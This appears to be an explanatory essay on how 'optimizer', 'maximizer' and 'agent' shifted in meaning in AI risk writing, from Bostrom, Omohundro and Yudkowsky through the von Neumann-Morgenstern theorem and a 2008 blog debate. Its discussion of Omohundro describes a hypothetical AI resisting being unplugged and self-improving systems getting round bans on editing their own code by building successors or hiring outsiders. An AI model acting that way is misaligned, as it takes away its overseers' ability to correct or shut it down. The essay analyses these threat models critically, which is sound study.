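# How the meanings of "optimizer", "maximizer" and "agent" changed in writing on AI risk

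## What the three words meant before AI risk writing used them

Writing on AI risk is about whether advanced AI systems could do catastrophic harm, in particular by pursuing goals that nobody meant to give them. In the 2000s and early 2010s, authors in this field often used "optimizer", "maximizer" and "agent" for the same imagined machine, a system that works out which of its possible actions has the highest expected utility (roughly, how good the results are on average) and then takes that action. The AI systems that companies later built were mostly large neural networks, which people train rather than program line by line. For those systems, it was much less clear that the three words described the same thing, or that an argument about maximizers also applied to agents.

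Mathematicians and programmers used the word "optimizer", economists used "maximizer", and AI researchers used "agent" in a technical sense much wider than the everyday one.

### Optimizers

An optimization problem consists of a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate a score. An optimizer is an algorithm that takes such a problem and finds a candidate with a high score, ideally the highest. For example, the candidates might be all the driving routes from Lyon to Turin, and the score might be minus the travel time. Statisticians usually minimize a "loss" and control engineers a "cost", which is equivalent to maximizing the negative of that function.

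A route planner is an optimizer in this sense, but calling it one implies very little about it. The program prints a route and stops. It does not drive, and its operation does not depend on whether anyone follows the route. Its inputs do not include whether someone is about to switch off the computer.

Usage was not always consistent, though. *Rational Decisions*, a set of lecture slides by Stuart Russell and Dawn Song for an AI course at Berkeley, describes the "optimizer's curse". An investor has an unbiased but noisy estimate of the profit from each of several possible investments. The highest estimate tends to be too high, so an investor who picks that investment usually earns less than estimated. If ten investments all have a true profit of zero, and the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. The "optimizer" in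 that phrase is the investor, someone who chooses and acts. From 2018 on, AI safety researchers proposed stricter definitions, with trained neural networks in mind.

### Maximizers

The economist's maximizer is an idealized chooser that always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome. If action $a$ leads to outcome $s$ with probability $P(s \mid a)$, then

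$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

and the rule is to take the action with the largest $EU(a)$. Say one option gives a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10, and another gives a 50% chance of an outcome worth 16, with nothing otherwise. The first comes to 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the second to 0.5 × 16 = 8. The maximizer takes the first, although the second has the bigger prize.

The rule grew out of the study of gambling. According to the fourth edition (2021) of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Antoine Arnauld proposed maximizing expected money in 1662. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, after noticing that Arnauld's formula worked badly for large sums such as investments in trading voyages. He explained that an extra coin matters less to someone who already has many. Using utility instead of money can change which bet a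 person takes. Suppose the prizes above are dollars and the chance of the $16 rises to 60%. The riskier bet now wins $9.60 on average and the safer one $9. But if a person's utility is the square root of the dollars won, the riskier bet has an expected utility of 2.4 and the safer one about 2.85, so that person still takes the safer bet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the formalism allows the probabilities to be either the chooser's own degrees of belief or objective chances. The same encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* presents expected utility theory as the orthodox account of how people *should* choose. Their actual choices fit it only loosely. Herbert Simon won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for early work showing that "satisficing", settling for an option that is good enough, describes human decisions better.

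### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

It is not obvious that a sensible chooser's values should take the form of numbers, let alone numbers that one averages. The classic argument that they should comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it with four axioms, which in plain words are:

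- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: tiny changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

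If a chooser's preferences obey all four, there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the chooser weakly prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ exactly when

$$\sum_\omega L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_\omega M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature.

To construct $u$, we assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability $p$ at which the chooser is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and getting the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a $p$ exists. Russell and Song present this as the standard way to measure a person's utilities. Independence then lets us replace every outcome inside a lottery with its equivalent mix of best and worst, which reduces each lottery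 to a single probability of getting the best outcome. That probability is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, and the chooser prefers the lottery for which it is higher.

The preferences come first, and the utility function summarizes them. The theorem shows that preferences that obey the axioms can be *represented* as if they came from maximizing the average of some $u$. It does not show that the chooser calculates anything, that $u$ is simple, or that any real person or machine obeys the axioms.

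People usually defend that last step with an argument about exploitation. Russell and Song describe a chooser who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with C, it will pay a cent to get B, another cent to get A, and a third to get C back, and it can repeat this until its money is gone. Levine adds that competition may weed out such choosers, and so favour systems that look like maximizers even if nobody designed them that way. This is a decent argument for transitivity but a weaker one for completeness, an axiom that philosophers disagree about and that AI risk writers later disputed too.

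### A utility function outside the machine or inside it

Russell and Song show that an agent can be fully rational without representing utilities or probabilities. Their example is a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe by looking up each position in a table and making the move listed there. A second program might instead work through all the possible continuations on every turn, score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and pick the move with the best guaranteed result. The two programs can play identical games, although only the second contains a utility function.

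An observer can describe both as maximizing utility, and the theorem can't be used to distinguish them because its only input is preferences. The table-driven program is an *as-if maximizer*, meaning that its choices fit a utility function, whether or not it contains one.

Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the third edition (2010) of their textbook, gives an even simpler example. A robot vacuum cleaner operates in a world of two squares, and its program is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Suppose an outside judge awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean. No other program does better on average. If the judge also deducts a point for every move, the same program does badly, because it keeps moving back and forth long after both squares are clean. Whether the program counts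 as a maximizer therefore depends on a scoring rule chosen by someone outside it.

Behaviour also does not determine which utility function to write down. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. The chooser who took the 90% chance of 10 over the 50% chance of 16 could instead have valued the second prize at 20 and put its probability at 40%. The expected value is still 8, so the choice is the same.

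Lookup tables are practical only for toy problems. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess would need at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. Any machine that copes with a rich environment therefore has to compute its actions, but that doesn't mean it needs a utility function. A set of if-then rules or a neural network could compute its actions and do well without any internal part that scores outcomes.

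### Agents

*Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The definition is deliberately broad, and Roli's revised slides for the book, also titled *Intelligent agents*, list thermostats alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig allow that a pocket calculator could be viewed as an agent whose action is to display "4", though they think this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They intend the word as a tool for analysis, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

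The same chapter distinguishes the *agent function*, which pairs every possible history of observations with an action, from the *agent program*, the code that produces those actions. These are AI terms for the distinction between the two tic-tac-toe players. An outsider could record the function, and many different programs can implement it.

The textbook also uses "agent" in a stronger sense. The fourth edition first describes an agent as "just something that acts", then adds that people expect computer agents to operate autonomously, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. A thermostat meets the first description but hardly any of the second. A reader can easily move from one sense to the other without noticing.

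Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a score, uses "agent" for one of the two parts of a loop. At each step the agent receives some information about its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. They say in a footnote that engineers would write "controller", and that they chose "agent" because it means something to a wider audience.

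The agent's boundary can lie inside a machine. In one of their examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. The "agent" is only the part that checks whether the battery level is high or low and decides whether to search for cans, wait, or go and recharge. The robot's other control systems, such as those for navigation and the gripper, are outside the agent. A single robot may contain several agents in this sense, each with its own boundary.

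### Policy, reward and gradient descent

A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The can-collecting robot's policy could be as simple as searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, describes the policy as essentially the agent's brain and adds that people often say "policy" in place of "agent", as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward."

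*Reward* is the number that reinforcement learning uses to update the policy. The can-collecting robot's designers might give it 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. The aim of training is a policy with a high total reward over time, on average. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of such a signal. They also treat the computation of reward as external to the agent because it defines the agent's task.

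*Gradient descent* is the usual way to adjust the weights. The algorithm measures how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. If a network has a single weight $w$ and a loss of $(w-3)^2$, the slope at $w = 0$ is −6, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6, then 1.08, then about 1.46, approaching 3. Large networks apply the same step to billions of weights.

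In the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next word or word fragment. The loss for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next, and the overall loss is the average over all predictions. Raising that probability from 25% to 50% cuts the loss for that prediction from 1.39 to 0.69. In reinforcement learning there is often no correct answer to compare with, so many algorithms use trial runs to estimate which changes to the weights would raise the expected reward, then adjust the weights in that direction.

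In this setup, "optimizer" and "agent" refer to different things. Gradient descent is an optimizer in the computing sense, and programmers call it one. It searches over possible weights, and the network it finds takes the actions. Russell and Norvig's design for a learning agent has the same division, with a "learning element" that makes improvements and a "performance element" that selects actions. Sutton and Barto use "agent" for both parts, the learner and the decision maker. When people replace "agent" with "policy", they leave out the learner, so the sentence about trying to maximize reward describes only the network. Researchers later argued at length about whether a trained network does try to maximize reward.

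### One machine that fits all three words

The utility-based agent is the most elaborate of the basic designs in *Intelligent Agents*, apart from the learning agent. It keeps a running estimate of the state of the world. For each action it could take, it uses a model to predict the possible results and their probabilities, scores each result with a utility function, and averages the scores, weighted by probability. It then takes the action with the highest average.

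All three words apply to a machine that perceives, searches a set of actions for the one with the highest expected utility, and acts. It is an optimizer because it searches for the highest score. It is a maximizer because that score is expected utility, and the machine itself contains the utility function. It is an agent, in both the weak and the strong sense, because it perceives and acts. Someone with this design in mind can use the words interchangeably without saying anything false.

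The goal-based design was also a natural one to have in mind. Russell and Norvig point out that it is flexible. To send a goal-based taxi somewhere else, one changes the destination, whereas a taxi that runs on fixed rules needs new rules for every turn. They call the wider pattern, in which people supply an objective and the machine pursues it, the "standard model", and find it in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics as well as AI. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes a consensus in the field around the rational agent, with its objectives defined by utility theory.

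*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) gives an example that depends on combining the three meanings. It describes a hypothetical chess robot whose utility function rewards winning games. An unplugged robot wins nothing, so a robot that maximizes expected utility will try to stop people from unplugging it. This argument requires the robot to have a model of the world that includes plugs and people, a utility function that it applies to the model's predictions, and actions that reach beyond the board. A chess program that searches only over legal moves is an optimizer, but none of those moves protects the plug. A lookup table for chess could fit the same utility function as long as play stays on the board, but it has no entry for someone about to unplug it. A thermostat is an agent by the textbook definition, but it does nothing to stop people from switching it off.

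## From minds to optimization processes: Yudkowsky, 2001 to 2008

In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wrote about how to build a "Friendly AI", an advanced AI that would help people and not harm them. At first he described it as a mind with goals. By 2004 he preferred to call it an optimization process, a term he meant to cover natural selection as well as people and machines.

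### Goals as mental images

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) distinguished goal-oriented behaviour from goal-oriented cognition. Behaviour is goal-oriented if it steers the world, or a piece of it, towards a particular state or set of states. His example is a thermostat that turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74. Cognition is goal-oriented if a mind has one image of the world as it is and another of the world as it should be, and chooses actions that it predicts will lead from the first to the second. He defined a "goal" as "a piece of mental imagery present within an intelligent mind", so the thermostat has no goal in his sense.

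He also imagined an adding machine that wanders among numbers. It finds 62 and adds 5, then finds 63 and adds 4, then finds 65 and adds 2. An observer would guess that it is aiming for 67, and would predict that it will add 3 to 64. The machine might store the number 67 and subtract each number it finds from it, or it might have a separate reflex for each number it has met before. If it then finds 61 and adds 8, the observer can rule out that it is subtracting correctly, since it would have added 6, but it might still be a machine that lacks the right reflex for 61. So the two kinds of adding machine, unlike the two tic-tac-toe programs, can behave differently in unfamiliar cases.

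Yudkowsky wrote, "Any real-world AI will employ goal-oriented cognition." An AI that always took the first option in alphabetical order would keep undoing its own work. He argued that, as far as anyone knew, a mind could act coherently only by modelling the world and the results of its actions. His example of an adding machine suggests a limit to this argument, because a list of reflexes can produce coherent action in every case it covers.

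The goal system Yudkowsky described was already close to an expected-utility maximizer. In one example, action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, so A is worth 14.81 more. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A then has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. Intermediate goals, such as getting into the car in order to drive to work, only save computation. With enough computing power, the system could drop them and predict how well each possible action would serve its final goals. He thought an AI should regard itself as approximating this procedure, which is equivalent to the expected-utility rule.

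### A Really Powerful Optimization Process

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a Friendly AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and then act where those wishes agree. In a "misleading terminology alert" in the introduction, he explained that he still called the machine an "Artificial Intelligence" or "superintelligence", although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. Later he used that phrase to warn readers against treating the machine as a god.

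Samantha Atkins, whose question Yudkowsky printed in the document, objected that the machine would still be a solution from outside humanity, whatever he called it. Yudkowsky himself used the new name loosely. In one list of things that humanity might choose to create, he included "superintelligence" and "optimization process" as separate items.

Yudkowsky went back to the economist's vocabulary when he explained the danger. An AI trained to make humans smile, he wrote, might acquire a utility function it could satisfy by covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. He also recalled one of his first worries about Friendly AI, that a "self-modifying expected utility maximizer with a constant utility function" would not let anyone tamper with that function. He said he knew the mathematics then but not its standard names. The AI he had in mind in 2004 was still, at least in these examples,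 an expected-utility maximizer. Human psychology, by contrast, "doesn't run on utility functions," he wrote, so a utility function would describe human values imperfectly from the start.

### Three cases to generalize from

Yudkowsky explained how he came to the new term in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 25 September 2008. In 2002 he had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence. He saw the two as opposites, because natural selection is blind and has to try everything out in reality, while people can look ahead and try things out in their heads. Because he was comparing only two cases, he noticed how they differed but not what they had in common.

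The third case came from a science-fiction story Yudkowsky never finished, in which a physical effect forces a particular outcome to happen. If C has to happen, then B, which leads to C, has to happen too, and so does A, which leads to B. The effect neither thinks nor evolves, but it produces the kind of unlikely chain of events that a planner would arrange. Each of the three cases "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

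Yudkowsky thought the word "goal" had got in his way, because "a goal is a mentalistic object" and people who hear it imagine something that *wants*. They then ask whether some goals are better than others, or whether an AI would realize that its goals weren't what its programmers meant. Those questions make no sense for the device in the story, which has no opinion about the outcome it forces. The change of vocabulary affected his view of the risk, because someone who pictures a mind may expect it to give up a foolish goal, which they would not expect of the device. He had been unsure whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. Afterwards he concluded that the AI goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and filled the universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

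One commenter complained that *My Naturalistic Awakening* does not connect the new concept to that conclusion, which seems fair. The phrase about squeezing the future does not specify which region the future ends up in, so a prediction of paperclips or useless computers also needs a premise about what the system prefers. A fictional device can show that it is conceivable for something without a mind to force outcomes, but not that an AI would resemble the device.

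Yudkowsky was also telling the story from memory several years later, and he admitted that he wasn't sure what year things had happened. The change was probably less abrupt than he made it sound. In 2001 he had already described thermostats and single-celled blobs that steer their surroundings without any mental images, and he had allowed that some goal-oriented behaviour might be visible in a blob's genes. By 2004 he had a single name for everything that steers, with or without a mind, and he thought it described an advanced AI more accurately than "intelligence" did.

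### Optimization power in bits

In *Optimization* (2008), posted earlier the same month, Yudkowsky proposed a five-step method for measuring how strongly a process optimizes.

1. List all the possible outcomes and count them. If they form a continuum, use a measure, which assigns a size to each region of it.
2. Rank the outcomes by the preferences of the process.
3. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that actually happened.
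4. Divide by the total number of outcomes. The result is the probability that a random pick would do at least as well.
5. Take the reciprocal of that probability, and then its logarithm to base 2.

If $S$ is the set of outcomes and $s^*$ is the one that happened, then

$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{|S|}{|\{s \in S : s \succeq s^*\}|} \text{ bits,}$$

where $s \succeq s^*$ means that $s$ ranks at least as high as $s^*$.

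Suppose a room could be at any of 64 temperatures and a thermostat keeps it at one of the best two. A random pick would do as well 2 times in 64, or 1 in 32. Since 32 is 2^5, the thermostat has exerted 5 bits of optimization power. Each further bit halves the size of the target. A process with 20 bits of power can hit a target containing about one in a million of the possible outcomes, since 2^20 is about a million.

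Yudkowsky's example was a Toyota Corolla. It has very roughly 10^29 atoms, and hardly any of the ways to arrange them would make a working car. The Corolla is therefore highly optimized, but it is not optimal, because some other arrangements would be faster or use less fuel.

The measure requires only a ranking of outcomes. Yudkowsky noted that judging decisions made under uncertainty also requires a utility function, which makes it possible to count the plans whose expected utility is at least as high as the chosen plan's. In this more formal part of his writing, expected utility is an addition to the idea of optimization, and a process can score many bits without calculating anything.

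Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which he defined as *efficient* optimization. He suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. By that standard he called evolution stupid because it takes so much more time and material than human engineers do, even though they could not yet build a butterfly. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008), he also required intelligence to work in many domains.

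Readers found problems with the measure at once. One pointed out that if resources don't count, the "best" algorithm is usually to try every possibility. Dividing by resources solves that problem for intelligence, but not for optimization power. Another objected that the number seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem space. In the thermostat example, adding 64 even worse temperatures to the list would raise the score from 5 bits to 6, although the thermostat behaved exactly as before. The economist Robin Hanson, who also wrote for the blog, asked how the proposed definition distinguished intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things.

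A subtler objection in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* was to Yudkowsky's claim that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimization process. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. Then a 10-bit result is evidence *against* there being one, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. Yudkowsky conceded in the post that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal, like expected utility. Researchers made further criticisms of the measure from 2018 on.

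### When to call something an optimization process

To apply the measure we have to know what a process prefers, and it is easy to invent preferences after seeing the outcome. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, someone could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit the mind with 30 bits. Hanson raised the general problem under *Optimization*, writing that without some limit on the possible preferences, we could explain any behaviour as the optimization of something. He found it interesting that this didn't cause much trouble in practice.

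Yudkowsky's answer was a test based on prediction. It is useful to think of a process as optimizing when its goals are an easier guide to what will happen than its exact internal state and actions. Someone who plays chess against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, can predict that the computer will win without being able to predict its moves. After a billiards shot there is normally no such shortcut, and the only way to predict where the balls will stop is to follow every collision. (The word "goals", which he called mentalistic later that month, is part of the test.)

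He also gave a more formal version, which compares the length of a message that describes events directly with the length of one that states a process's preferences and how powerful it is, plus whatever else is needed to describe the events. If the second message is shorter, the thing is worth treating as an optimization process. The 30 coin flips fail this test because the supposed preference takes as long to write down as the flips. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he added the case of a coin that always lands heads. Saying "the coin always comes up heads" is enough to describe it, without adding that the coin *wants* to land heads.

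Yudkowsky recognized that the answer depends partly on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a person's behaviour from the workings of the brain, without mentioning what the person wants. The test can also exclude parts of natural selection, although he meant the term to include it. One variant of a gene may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Such a cycle gives no consistent ranking, and Yudkowsky said one can't interpret it as optimization.

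### Where Yudkowsky swapped the words

Yudkowsky explained his use of "optimization process" in a reply to a commenter named Will. Will had pointed out under *Optimization* that what a person can build depends on the surrounding society. With a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, he might put together a motor vehicle, but on a desert island the best he could manage might be a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of optimization processes "rather than just saying 'optimizer'". A nuclear power plant, he said, takes an economy and a history of science, so it has no single optimizer behind it. His other reason was to describe natural selection.

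Yudkowsky didn't keep to this rule. The same post refers to "an optimizer that exerts 20 bits of power". In October he wrote about the preferences of "the agent or optimization process", and he switched between "optimizer" and "mind" when he discussed how to tell whether one is present. These swaps do little harm, because the measure doesn't depend on what is inside the system.

A passage in *My Naturalistic Awakening* is more of a problem. After defining the broad class, Yudkowsky says he could now see sensory information flowing into the optimization process and motor instructions flowing out, with a model that links actions to outcomes "and the utility function over the outcomes" in the middle. If the corresponding utility function were put in, he writes, "the result would be an optimizer that would steer the future anywhere".

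This is the textbook's utility-based agent, and it does not fit the three cases he had generalized from. Natural selection has no model of the future and no utility function. The device in the story just forces an outcome. Humans do have models of the world, but by his own account they do not act according to utility functions.

Yudkowsky used the words interchangeably only some of the time. His definition of an optimization process includes many things that are not expected-utility maximizers, and he said so when readers asked. But when he turned to advanced AI, he moved from the general term to one particular design without pointing out the step or arguing for it.

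### The exchange with Roko

A commenter called Roko quoted that passage in the discussion under *My Naturalistic Awakening* and made three objections. First, some minds, including Roko's own, are not optimization processes of the kind described. Second, although a utility maximizer would not knowingly change its utility function, Roko had seen no evidence that other minds would turn into utility maximizers as they modified themselves. Third, mathematical simplicity is no reason to build a utility maximizer. Roko wrote that Yudkowsky had "equated 'mind' with 'utility maximizing agent'", which made utility maximizers look like the only kind of AI anyone could build.

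Roko was no more careful with the words. The same comment mentions a "rational economic agent (AKA Bayesian utility maximizer, AKA optimization process)".

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied to the first objection. He wrote that not every optimization process deserves to be called a mind, but that Roko's mind surely did try to direct the future towards outcomes Roko preferred. Roko agreed, but called this a different property. He argued that any intelligent agent sometimes acts to bring about certain outcomes, but that this doesn't imply it has a utility function and maximizes its expected value. Roko distinguished an optimizer, in the sense of something that steers the future, from an expected-utility maximizer about as clearly as anyone did in 2008.

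Roko also doubted that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem was relevant, because it assumes a fixed set of possible outcomes, which a mind would outgrow as it became more intelligent. Yudkowsky had already replied to a similar point under *Optimization*. He wrote that people who dig for geothermal energy to light their homes want the same thing as the old candle makers, even though they rely on physics the candle makers never suspected. He allowed that a mind might have to restate its final values in new terms.

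Richard Hollerith then asked for an example of a mind that is not a utility maximizer, saying he had trouble imagining one. A mind that maximizes the probability of some condition is a utility maximizer, with a utility of 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A human mind might still have a utility function even if it is too complicated for anyone to describe.

Roko answered with a toy universe with only two states, A and B, and a program that outputs A, then B, then starts again. Suppose that utility depends only on the current state. If one state is worth more than the other, a maximizer would stay in it. If they are worth the same, every behaviour is equally good, including alternating. By contrast, a program that outputs A and stops fits a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B.

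Legg replied with a utility function for the alternating program. It equals 1 if the states alternate and 0 otherwise. Another commenter wrote a more formal version that splits time into pairs of steps, starting at time 0, and gives 2 points for B followed by A, 1 point for a half match, and 0 otherwise. This works if the program's first A arrives at time 1. If it arrives at time 0, every pair is A followed by B, and the program gets zero, the lowest possible score. The function therefore has to be written to fit the behaviour, including its exact timing.

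Roko's response was that the objection had been about utility functions over *states* of the universe. If utility can depend on whole histories, then "trivially every agent is a utility maximizer". To see why, take any policy $\pi$, and any history made up of actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and observations $o_1, o_2, \dots$. Define

$$U_\pi(\text{history}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}) \text{ for every } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

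A system that follows $\pi$ always gets a utility of 1, and no history scores higher. So $\pi$ maximizes expected utility whatever the probabilities are. The same construction works for a thermostat and for a program that prints the number 7 forever.

Even someone with circular preferences can be described as a utility maximizer. Another commenter argued that a mind can have nontransitive preferences, which do not translate into a utility function, so not all minds are utility maximizers. That is correct if utility is assigned to the options themselves. But someone who keeps paying to go round in a circle is maximizing a utility function that values the round trip. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in *Optimization*, where he called such cycling stupid unless the states along the way were valuable in themselves.

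The construction is valid but useless for prediction, because nobody can write down $U_\pi$ without knowing everything that $\pi$ does. It also fails Yudkowsky's message-length test, since any description of $U_\pi$ must contain a description of $\pi$. Like the coin that always lands heads, the alternating program fails the test because "A, B, repeat" is shorter than a description of any goal we could assign to it. By that test, the program is not worth calling an optimization process, even though Legg's utility function fits it perfectly.

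Roko had trouble defending the restriction to states, however. Carl Shulman asked who had ever proposed it. He said that standard accounts, including the Omohundro paper Roko often relied on, use histories of the world, and that someone who values pleasure has to use histories because pleasure takes time. Roko conceded the point about the literature and asked for references. Legg suggested his own thesis or any textbook on reinforcement learning.

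Reinforcement learning textbooks use a narrower kind of utility function than $U_\pi$. The utility of a history is typically a sum of rewards, each of which depends on the situation and the action at that step. A robot that maximizes such a sum for collecting cans will do some things and not others, so saying that a robot maximizes it can be false. "This system maximizes utility" is true of every system if utility can depend on history in any way, but some simple programs don't fit the description if utility depends only on the current state. The sentence is useful only with a restriction somewhere between these two.

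Yudkowsky himself replied briefly to Roko that not all minds are good optimizers and that "humans in particular are hacks". He thought it should be obvious that he did not regard humans as expected-utility maximizers. He had also written about aims for a Friendly AI, such as preserving people's self-determination, that were hard to interpret as maximizing expected utility. "Still, the insight is the insight," he added. His reply answered the objection about human minds, but not the objection that he had described a single AI design as if there were no others.

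Two other commenters then argued about how closely real AI systems would resemble utility maximizers. One thought that AIs would come closer than animals or people do, because they would be more rational, have more resources and waste less, and because AIs that run around in circles would sell badly. The other expected the first AI to be "a mass of hacks that work", because a system with limited computing power can't find the best action every time and has to take shortcuts, even in deciding how long to think. This commenter thought that AIs close to utility maximizers would be the ones that turn everything into paperclips, while AIs further from them would make more mistakes, be more like humans, and be less likely to become vastly more capable in a short time. The first commenter was not persuaded, and wrote that "criticising optimisers is criticising all intelligent agents".

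## The utility maximizer as the model of advanced AI: Omohundro and Bostrom, 2003 to 2014

Roko and the other commenters of 2008 disagreed about how closely real AIs would resemble utility maximizers. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on self-improving software, had already argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would turn itself into something close to a utility maximizer, whatever it was at the start. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, relied less on the idea of a maximizer. His two best-known claims are about "agents" with "final goals", although some of his examples work only if the agent maximizes.

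### Why any AI would improve itself

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) argued that all self-improving AIs change in the same direction. We can therefore predict roughly where they will end up without knowing where they started, even though someone who understands today's version of a system may not understand the version it writes tomorrow.

Omohundro gave a short version of the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies whatever the goal is, and whether the system's builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

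This definition already assumes utility maximization because, as Hollerith pointed out to Roko, a system that maximizes the probability of a single condition is a utility maximizer. The rest of the argument matters more when goals conflict or come in degrees. Omohundro's example was a robot that must play both chess and checkers and decide how much each game counts.

The next premise is that such a system will improve itself. Faster algorithms or better learning would help with everything it does later, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to adopt them. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) thought that people could not reliably prevent this. A system forbidden to edit its own code could build a second system with the new design, hire outsiders to act for it, or run improved code through an interpreter.

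This premise holds only if the system also counts changes to itself among its possible actions and can predict their effects. A route planner would find better routes with a better algorithm, but it only compares routes. Omohundro partly allowed for this by limiting his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems that can model the effects of their actions. At Stanford he said that a self-improving system would need formal models of its own program and hardware, and that nobody had built one yet.

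### The price of a circular preference

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem starts from axioms, and Omohundro saw that an AI with a complicated history might not obey them. He asked what the AI would lose by breaking them. He used the word "vulnerability" for anything that makes a system use up resources (space, time, matter or usable energy) with no benefit by its own standards.

In Memphis, Omohundro described a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it starts in New York with $1,000, each trip costs $100, and it always values being in the city it prefers at more than $100. It travels to Memphis, then to Chicago, then back to New York, where it is $300 poorer and has gained nothing. After ten trips it is in Memphis with no money left to travel.

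No utility function over cities fits these preferences, because Memphis would need a higher number than itself. A system that assigned 3 to Memphis, 2 to New York and 1 to Chicago would travel to Memphis at most once and then stay there.

Omohundro expected an AI to look for such weaknesses before they did it any harm. Evolution, he said, removes irrational behaviour only in situations that actually occur. He remembered a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. A self-improving system could consider such situations in advance. He concluded that self-improvement makes all systems, however they began, converge on "this small class of rational economic systems".

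The strength of this pressure depends on the prices. If the preferred city is worth only $80 and the trip still costs $100, the system stays where it is and loses nothing, although its preferences are still circular. It could also adopt a rule against returning to a city it has left, which would limit its losses to two trips. It doesn't acquire a utility function over cities in either case. Omohundro said in Memphis that a system would remove its irrationalities if this was "not too expensive in terms of resources". The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that a system has reason to remove the inconsistencies it expects to waste more resources than removing them would take. An AI that expects to run for centuries among clever competitors might have reason to remove most of its inconsistencies.

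### From "as if" to a stored utility function

In the Memphis talk, Omohundro took the theorem to mean that any agent must behave "as if it maximizes the expected utility" of some function, or else be open to exploitation. That claim is about behaviour, but shortly afterwards he referred to a component inside the machine when he said, "The utility function is critical to have explicitly represented".

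The gap between behaving like a rational economic agent and containing the parts of one had been harder to see in Omohundro's 2007 Summit talk, because he included the parts in his definition. He said that a rational economic agent has to have a utility function and a probability distribution, which "are represented separately". He then stated the theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. A listener could easily infer that such an agent must also contain the two parts, but the tic-tac-toe program with the lookup table contains neither, and no opponent can exploit it.

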